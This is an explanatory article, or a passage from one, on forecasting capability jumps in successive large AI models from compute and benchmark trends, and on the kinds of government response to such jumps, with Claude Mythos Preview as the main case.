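# Forecasting capability jumps in larger AI models and the government responses to them

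## Model generations, scale and the kinds of government response

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop large AI models in succession, each usually more capable than the last. Most of the gains are gradual, but occasionally a model improves on earlier ones by more than the previous trend predicts for the time elapsed. This is called a capability jump, and governments have to decide whether to respond to it. Forecasters try to predict both the jumps and the government responses. The best-known recent case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports tests of the model, describes "a larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases". The company withheld the model from general release, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws.

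### Parameters, training data and compute

A large language model is a neural network, which is made of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are called parameters or weights, and large models have many billions of them. To train the model, the developer feeds it text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

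The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge by exposing it to an enormous and varied body of data. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, for example through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs (such as a program that passes its tests) and penalizes bad ones. Computing power also matters when people use the model. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a longer chain of steps can solve harder problems with no change to the parameters.

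Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining there is a simple approximation, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, took over from earlier work:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *C* is compute, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The six has a plain origin. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the network makes its prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and in about four more when the algorithm works out how the parameter should change. Hoffmann and colleagues built a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so its compute was

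6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The formula is rough. For Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, it gives 5.0 × 10²³, while Hoffmann and colleagues put the true budget at 5.76 × 10²³. This error hardly matters when successive models differ by factors of ten. A more serious limit is that the formula describes one pass over a fixed text, so it fits reinforcement learning poorly, because that training uses much of its compute to generate the model's own attempts.

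### What makes a successor larger

A new model can have more parameters, training data or compute, and these do not always increase together. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as many training tokens. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, although a forecast based on parameter count alone would have favored Gopher.

Before Chinchilla, developers were usually advised to put most of any extra compute into parameters. With ten times the compute, they were to make the model 5.5 times bigger and use only 1.8 times the data. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate, or about 3.2 times each. This works out to roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies this rule of thumb, which gives the lowest prediction error for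 a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a small model on far more data than the ratio suggests, because a small model is cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B, one of several cases that *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites, has the same number of parameters as Chinchilla, but Meta reportedly trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives a training compute of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost eleven times Chinchilla's.

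Parameter counts also mislead for mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each token. Their advertised totals can be very large while the compute per token stays modest, so *N* in the formula should count only the active parameters.

Training compute is the most useful of these measures for forecasting because it reflects both model size and data. It also requires chips, electricity and money on a scale that outsiders can partly track. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the same properties attracted regulators, and several laws and orders have used training compute thresholds as triggers.

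### Version numbers and size tiers

Until GPT-5, the names of OpenAI's models were a fair guide to their scale. Pretraining compute rose roughly a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, according to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that another step of the same size as earlier ones would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI instead probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks such figures. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because post-training offered better returns and competitors left little time for a bigger run. GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including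 coding.

The same analysis predicted that GPT-6 would probably return to larger runs. GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, and the reporter 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, described it as OpenAI's largest training project so far, with more than 100,000 chips used for pretraining. That fits the prediction, although the amount of compute also depends on how long the chips ran and how efficiently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", so scale alone does not explain its capabilities.

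Conversely, a small change in version number can accompany a large change in model size. Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released in July 2026, is three times the size of its predecessor, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

Whether a model is a new size tier or an update within a tier is more informative than its version number. A size tier is a class of models that a developer offers as a distinct step up in scale, normally at a higher price. An update replaces a model with a better one of the same class. Opus was Anthropic's top class until Mythos Preview opened a class above it, which the company released to the general public in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, called it "a significantly more powerful class of model" and noted that it cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, the next most capable. Anthropic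 released Fable 5 together with Claude Mythos 5 and explained that the two are one underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in the Mythos version for vetted users, so a forecaster should count them once. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 followed as updates.

The claim that Mythos-class models are physically larger is an inference. The account of training in the Mythos Preview system card gives no parameter count or compute figure, so outsiders can infer size only from the new class name and the price. Price is a loose guide, since Mythos 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview even though Anthropic expected users to find it comparable or somewhat stronger. Mythos 5.2 is cheaper still.

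A model's tier also doesn't determine how much it improves. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that scores on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of difficult programming work, rose from 32.4% for Fable 5.1 to 49.1% for Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5, from the class below, scored 45.5%, well above the older Fable model. A new tier is a reason to look for a jump, but forecasters who look only at new tiers will miss some of the large gains.

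### Effective compute

Raw compute becomes a less informative measure over time because training methods improve. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that models from different years can be compared. For example, if a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with a tenth of the compute, a model trained with the new method using 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP by the old method's standard.

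GPT-5 could represent an advance in effective compute even though its raw compute fell. Until about 2024, developers typically used a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the techniques behind reasoning models then let developers get the same result with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

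The adjustment is only as accurate as the estimate of the efficiency gain, and Epoch AI warns that its factor of ten comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. If a developer uses a large model to write training material for a small one, it is also unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one. The compute of a final training run also leaves out the experiments that led up to it, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 even though its final run was smaller. Effective compute is therefore better for comparing generations in broad terms than for ranking two models that are close together.

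Reliance on such corrections is growing. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. They added that larger pretraining runs still help.

### Government responses in order of force

A regulatory response is any government act that constrains or reviews a model. A company's voluntary restraint, such as Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview, does not count. The possible responses differ greatly in what they require.

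The mildest government response is a hearing or a public warning. Legislators question executives, or an agency tells banks and hospitals to prepare for a new kind of attack. This can change opinion and make stronger action easier later, but the developer may carry on as before.

Under a testing agreement, a developer lets government specialists examine a model, often before release. The US AI Safety Institute, set up in 2023, did most of its early evaluations in partnership with the companies, as Caputo notes. Such an agreement gives the government information about the model but does not by itself give it the right to stop a release.

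A government can informally ask a company to delay a model's release, without issuing a legal order. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models widely in July 2026 only after a period of restricted access that the Trump administration had requested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In its other report, Axios put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the delay. The doubt is reasonable, since a request puts more pressure on a company that knows the government has stronger means available.

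An executive order is a formal instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can set up reporting or testing schemes quickly because Congress does not have to vote. It can reach private companies only through powers that the law already gives the president or the agencies, and the next president can cancel it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the main US framework for advanced AI from 2023 until President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office. Many of the rules it had called for stayed in place while agencies worked to repeal them.

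Using existing powers directly goes further, because it immediately binds a named company. Export controls are the main example. The United States has used them since 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips. In June 2026 it applied them to models, when letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led to nearly three weeks of restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. A US official told Axios that the controls had been "effective" in making the company work with the administration.

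A new statute has the most force and takes the longest to enact. It can create new duties, attach penalties to them and outlast the government that passed it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security.

This ranking is by legal force, which can differ from practical effect. The request to OpenAI changed the release of a particular model within weeks, whereas a statute may take years to apply to anything.

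### Two forecasts in one

To say how likely a government is to act after the next model, a forecaster has to answer two questions that call for different knowledge. One is whether the model will be a jump, which depends on compute, algorithms and measurement. The other is whether the government will act if it is, which depends on politics, legal powers and what else is happening at the time. The standard rule of probability combines them:

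P(action) = P(jump) × P(action given jump) + P(no jump) × P(action given no jump)

Before anyone can fill in the terms, they need to define "action" by specifying which response, by which government and by what date. A hearing within three months is a very different event from a new statute within three months. The definition of "jump" should specify the kind of ability as well as the size of the gain. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its skill in attacking software, and an equal advance in translation would have given officials much less to worry about.

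The second half of the sum is easy to forget. Governments also act when no model has departed from the trend, because of an accident, an election or a bill that has been moving for years. The chip controls of 2022 concerned hardware and did not wait for any particular model. A forecaster who leaves this part out will credit the latest model with measures that were coming anyway. Rearranging the formula makes the point clearer:

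P(action) = P(action given no jump) + P(jump) × [P(action given jump) − P(action given no jump)]

The bracketed term measures how much a jump changes the odds of a government response. The larger it is, the more an error in the capability forecast distorts the policy forecast. When it is close to zero, even a perfect capability forecast barely helps predict policy.

Errors in the two parts can also cancel. Someone who expects too many jumps and too little government reaction may arrive at a sensible overall figure by luck, so each part needs checking against its own record. Capability forecasts can be checked with every new model, but forecasts of government reaction are harder to check because they can be tested only after a jump, and jumps are rare.

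## Predicting a larger model's abilities from its training compute

To judge whether a new model is a capability jump, a forecaster needs to know what ability to expect from its scale alone. Forecasters usually estimate the model's prediction error from its training compute, then estimate its test scores from the prediction error. Developers trust the estimate of prediction error enough to plan very expensive training runs around it. The estimate of test scores, which is the one that matters to people outside the company, is much less reliable.

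### From compute to loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −log *p* over a body of text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions, but even an ideal predictor would have some loss, because people can continue most sentences in more than one way. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to a model's size, data or training compute.

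Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, provided that none of the others was holding the model back. For compute spent in the best way, they found

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.050)

so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Doubling the parameters alone cuts the loss by about 5%. The model's shape, such as whether it has many narrow layers or a few wide ones, made little difference, which is why a forecaster can work from a few totals. The formula has loss falling toward zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew that this could not continue forever, but saw no sign of flattening in their data.

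Hoffmann and colleagues, whose Chinchilla model showed the value of more training data, put the flattening into the formula:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4 and *B* = 410.7. *E* is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. The other two terms are penalties for having a limited number of parameters (*N*) and a limited amount of data (*D*).

For a model of Chinchilla's size, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

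*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Suppose the developer now has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and data. Each grows about 3.2 times, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens:

*L* = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86.

Ten times the compute lowers the total loss by less than 4%, but the part that training can remove, which is the sum of the two penalties, shrinks by 29%. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%.

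### The dispute over the constants

These figures depend on constants that other researchers have challenged. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the same formula again. They obtained

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366.

The published constants matched the recovered data poorly, for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponents for print, and a small rounding error in an exponent matters when *D* is in the hundreds of billions. Their fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as members of the original team later confirmed. With the new constants, the tenfold increase in the example lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.92, a gain of about 0.05 instead of 0.07. The higher floor matters more for long-range forecasts. At a hundred times Chinchilla's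 compute, the original constants predict a loss of 1.81, which is below the new floor.

The practical advice held up better than the constants. The new fit recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, while the original constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the advice still held. It also cites work that traces the older disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues, who favored parameters over data, to details such as how each team counted parameters and tuned its small models. However, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports systematic biases in another of Hoffmann and colleagues' methods, which compares models of different sizes at the same compute and fits a parabola to their losses. Companies including Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft have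 used this method.

Even a careful fit to training runs can leave predictions for larger models very uncertain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set. Some of that spread came from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

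Loss curves are nearly flat at large scale, so a small disagreement about loss corresponds to a large one about compute. A forecaster can therefore predict fairly accurately what loss a given amount of compute will produce and still be badly wrong about how much compute a given loss requires. Predictions such as "this ability will arrive at 10²⁸ FLOP" are riskier because they depend on the second kind of estimate.

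### From loss to test scores

Knowing that loss fell from 1.94 to 1.86 is not enough to work out which new tasks the model can do. Loss is an average over all tokens, and in ordinary text most of them have little to do with any particular skill. Whether a calculation is right or a program runs depends on only a few tokens. The same average improvement could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a large advance in one narrow area. A small fall in loss also does not imply small effects, because the improvement compounds over long outputs. If loss falls by 0.072 per token, a typical passage of a hundred tokens becomes about 1,300 times more probable.

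Loss predicts ability well among models that share their training data, but poorly across developers. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, draw on earlier work showing that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models from six families by their loss on general web text and compared this with their ranking on hard reasoning tests. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. For successive commercial generations, the reliability of loss falls somewhere in between, because developers usually change the data as well as the scale.

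To get from loss to a test score, forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

Here *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is the difference between that and the top score, *L*₀ is the loss at the curve's midpoint and *k* sets the steepness. Scores stay near the guessing level for weak models, make most of their gain in the middle of the curve, and level off near the top for strong models. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3. It used training compute to predict the loss on the correct answers to test questions, then used an S-curve to turn that loss into a score.

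The predicted accuracy depends heavily on the position of the midpoint. In an invented example, a four-option test has a guessing score of 25% and a steepness of 50. The tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 35% to 89% if the midpoint is at a loss of 1.90, but only from 25% to 28% if it is at 1.80. A forecaster who has seen only models near the guessing level has almost no data to tell these cases apart.

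*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces another difficulty, specific to multiple-choice tests, to the probability that a model places on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 30%. It scores a point if the other three options share the rest evenly, but scores nothing if one of them has 40%. Forecasting the probability of the correct answer is therefore not enough to predict the score.

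### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known real test of these methods. The company fitted a curve relating loss to compute, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *c* is the floor, to smaller models trained in the same way, some with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss shortly after the main run began, without any partial results from that run. The actual loss was very close to the prediction.

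OpenAI also predicted a skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems in Python, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that work. From models with a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, using

−mean(log pass rate) = *αC*^(−*k*).

On a logarithmic scale, a rise in the success rate from 0.1% to 1% counts for as much as one from 10% to 100%, so progress becomes visible long before a model solves a problem regularly. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were nearly as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

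The more important limitation is that the method leaves out some problems. It only works on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. It can therefore forecast how a rare success becomes a common one, but not the first success, which is often what people want to know about a larger model.

Trends can also reverse. On Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model judges whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out, earlier models did worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did very well. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline. OpenAI listed this as an example of abilities that "remain hard to predict" and hoped that developers would register forecasts for more abilities before large training runs. OpenAI's report gives no advance forecast for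 the result that drew the most public attention, a rise from the bottom tenth of test takers to the top tenth on a simulated bar exam.

### The debate over emergent abilities

Reversals and first successes raise the question of whether some abilities are unpredictable in principle. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that such abilities can't be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, scaling laws can't predict the abilities that would constitute a capability jump.

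In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". Their argument is easiest to see with a task whose answer is ten tokens long, on a test that accepts only a perfect answer. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it passes with probability *p*¹⁰:

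| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The skill improves steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a more general version, in which an underlying score rises smoothly with scale *s*, as *z* = *a* log *s* + *b*, and the test records only whether *z* exceeds a pass mark. The recorded ability then jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing sudden happened inside the model. When Schaeffer and his coauthors replotted published results with continuous measures, they found mostly smooth curves. They allowed that some real discontinuities might exist, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

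Later experiments support that concession. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two broad exams, MMLU and C-Eval, using accuracy, the probability assigned to the right answer, and the Brier score, a squared error that gives partial credit. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the loss had dropped below a certain level. This counts against the view that pass marks explain everything, but it also helps forecasters. If an ability appears at a particular loss, and compute predicts loss, then compute predicts when the ability will appear. However, forecasters must first find that level, and they can't tell where it is from a series of models that hasn't reached it.

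Chance may also affect whether a model learns a skill. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition several times, changing only the random numbers that set up each run. The results fell into two clusters, roughly those that had learned the skill and those that had not. The clusters remained when the paper replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the worst loss on any token of the answer. For a skill like this, it would be better to forecast the probability that a run of a certain size succeeds than to predict a single score, although a developer that can afford only one large run will never see the whole distribution of results.

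The clearest cases of real thresholds come from simple constructed tasks. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, regardless of how its answers are scored. This proves that real thresholds are possible, but it does not show that the abilities people worry about in commercial models, which have many layers and many ways to reach an answer, behave the same way.

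So the reply by Schaeffer and his coauthors explains many reported jumps but not all of them, and it offers limited reassurance in practice. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail measure and gradual on a finer one. The pass-or-fail measure is often the relevant one for policy, because a program that breaks into a computer either works or doesn't. Gradual improvement on a finer measure gives warning only to people who chose the right task in advance, measured partial progress on it and knew roughly where success begins.

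### Newer methods

Since 2024, researchers have tried to improve on the two-step forecast by using data from existing models or by finding a better quantity to extrapolate.

Ruan and colleagues proposed observational scaling laws in 2024. They reduced the benchmark scores of public models to a small number of underlying factors, on the theory that a model good at one test tends to be good at others, and then related those factors to compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a public score that combines many benchmarks, rests on a similar idea. The approach covers models from many developers and avoids the expense of training a series of models. But as Patel and colleagues point out, methods of this type need a broad set of models with scores above the floor, so they offer little help with a test that every current model fails.

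Models with the same pretraining compute differ widely in ability because developers refine them with varying success. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the ceiling that a developer can reach with good methods, which they defined as the 98th percentile of scores at a given compute. They fitted this ceiling as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, using about 5,000 models with published scores and 2,000 more that they tested themselves. At 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the ceiling was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test.

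They checked the method by fitting the curve to models from one period and applying it to models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. But a two-point error can mean that twice as many models beat the curve as intended, 4% instead of 2%. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve missed by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. The test also stayed within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so it shows that the ceiling was fairly stable over time but provides little evidence about much larger models. Zhang and colleagues did find support for part of the observational approach. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores, but only the main one rose clearly with compute.

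Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, went back to training models for the purpose and dropped loss from the calculation. They fitted accuracy *Q* directly to compute:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*

On multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted *Q* so that random guessing scored zero. The formula can produce an S-shaped curve with only two constants. If *α* is 0.2, a model that scores 1% reaches about 5% with ten times the compute and 16% with a hundred times. With the same increases, a model that scores 50% reaches 65% and then 76%.

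Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments on twelve benchmarks, using models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K. The direct fit had a relative error of about 2%, compared with more than 6% for the two-step method. The two-step curves often fit the smaller runs better but predicted the larger ones less accurately, because errors in the predicted loss grew when the S-curve converted them into scores.

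The range of compute was modest, though. Even the largest run used only about a fifteenth as much as Chinchilla, a model from 2022. The team also left out results less than five points above guessing because they were too noisy to fit, so this method has the same limitation as OpenAI's. The results also depend on the training data. Models trained only on a general web collection scored no better than chance on mathematics and programming, however much compute they used.

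Patel and colleagues developed proxy metrics to address the blind spot. A model that cannot solve a problem may still predict good steps toward the solution. The researchers feed it a solution by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record, token by token, how well its predictions match the expert's solution. They built 80 such measures, including how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five predictions. A weighted combination of these measures predicted how the 18 models ranked on hard reasoning tests with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text.

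To test forecasts over time, the researchers fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps of a model with 7 billion parameters and predicted its scores on ten easier benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute, though the proxy gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. A more important limitation is that the test used one model's earlier training to predict its later training. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the same curves apply to a larger successor. They also have not tested the method on agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with tools.

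Lourie and colleagues used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The accuracy of the prediction depended mostly on tuning, the search for good training settings such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Because larger models are much less sensitive to these settings, Lourie and colleagues attribute many failures of scaling laws at small scale to poor tuning. A large model can therefore appear to do better than the trend predicts simply because the small models used to fit the trend were badly tuned.

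Their results for long-range forecasts were less encouraging. Laws fitted to separate samples of runs agreed closely near the data but diverged farther out, because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor. For test scores, they cite an earlier study, also led by Lourie, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Most of the successes described above involve benchmarks that scale predictably and extrapolations of less than twentyfold. GPT-4 is the exception, but in that case OpenAI controlled the whole series of models and chose which problems to include.

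### Reinforcement learning and computation at answer time

Nearly all of these methods treat pretraining compute as the cause of ability. This omitted little in 2023, when reinforcement learning mainly taught models to give answers that people preferred. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions, which changes what a model can do.

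Data from Zhang and colleagues show that the baseline can move a lot. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% among the earliest models to 94% among the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Post-training explains only part of these gains, because later models of the same size often train on far more data. But when the researchers compared models at equal compute, the ceilings fitted to older models mostly held, and mathematics was the clearest exception, with new models repeatedly beating the old ceiling. Similarly, base models, which have had no post-training, already score close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following.

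Pretraining compute is still a reasonable guide to how much a model knows. It is a weaker guide to how well a model reasons, but it still matters there. Zhang and colleagues found that the performance ceiling after post-training rises more consistently with compute than base models' scores do, and that larger models' advantage on mathematics was greater among later models. A bigger pretraining run seems to raise what a model can achieve after post-training.

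Computation at answer time raises a separate problem, because one model can have many scores. The simplest way to use more of it is to let the model try repeatedly. Krajewski and colleagues extended their law to the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a HumanEval problem succeeds:

log(−log *Q*) = log *A* + *α* log *C* + *β* log *k* + *δ* log *C* log *k*

The last term allows compute and attempts to interact, and extra attempts helped more for models trained with more compute. The average relative error on held-out results was about 8%. The formula covers independent attempts but not longer chains of reasoning, and it assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

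Compute used after pretraining can have a very large effect when answers are easy to check. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Software attacks are often easy to check, since the attacker can see whether the program got in. A forecast for such a skill therefore has to specify the number of attempts and the post-training assumed, because a model can far exceed its pretraining baseline just because its developer or user uses more compute later.

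## Measuring whether a new model is ahead of the trend

Developers often keep training compute secret, so outsiders can seldom forecast a model's abilities from its scale. But they know when each model came out, and measured ability has risen fairly steadily over time. A forecaster can therefore plot past models' scores against their release dates, fit a line and extend it to the next release. The line combines the effects of larger training runs, better algorithms and better data, so it doesn't explain progress, and it works only while their combined pace holds. It still gives forecasters a baseline for deciding whether a new model is a capability jump, and lets them express a lead in months.

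Published estimates of how far Claude Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend range from less than one month to seven months. They differ mostly because forecasters counted different tests, used different earlier models for comparison, and had results for different versions of Mythos Preview.

### Combining many tests into one score

No single test works for several years of models. Old tests are too easy for new models, new tests are too hard for old ones, and each developer reports its own selection. Examiners face a similar problem when they want to compare students who took different exams, and item response theory is their solution. It estimates the ability of every test taker and the difficulty of every test together, on one scale. Anthropic took its version from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, whose method Epoch AI uses for its public index, the ECI. In the usual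 logistic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *d*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. In an invented example, a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.1. A model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, and one with an ability of 160 scores 73%. On a benchmark with the same steepness but a difficulty of 165, the second model would score only 38%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This works even though most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks, as long as shared benchmarks link them.

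Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few tests connect the private results to the public ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not comparable.

The method is least reliable when a model's benchmark score is close to 100%. In the example, a rise from 50% to 52% implies 0.8 more points of ability, but a rise from 95% to 97% implies 5.3. A few faulty questions could change a score by two percentage points. Anthropic found that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's AECI score has wide error bars.

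### Distance from the line

Once every model has a score, the lead of a new one is simple to calculate:

months ahead = 12 × (score − score on the trend line) / (slope in points per year)

In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of eight of its models, ending with Opus 4.6, each of which had set a new company record. The line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, a lead of roughly five months (12 × 5.8 / 13.6). Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was about 1.0 point above the line, a lead of less than a month and within the error bars.

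To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Anthropic's later system card for Mythos 5 gives the best version of Mythos Preview a score of 158.91, with a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84. If the trend line were exact, that interval would correspond to a lead of about three to nine months. The interval reflects only how the score varies with the selection of benchmarks from those Anthropic already tracks. The company considers its choice of benchmarks the greatest source of uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths.

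An error in the scale itself matters less. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd reports hearing that Anthropic had fixed its scale to the wrong version of an older model, which made its scores too high. But shifting or stretching the whole scale also moves the trend line, so the lead in months stays the same.

### Slope ratios and the choice of breakpoint

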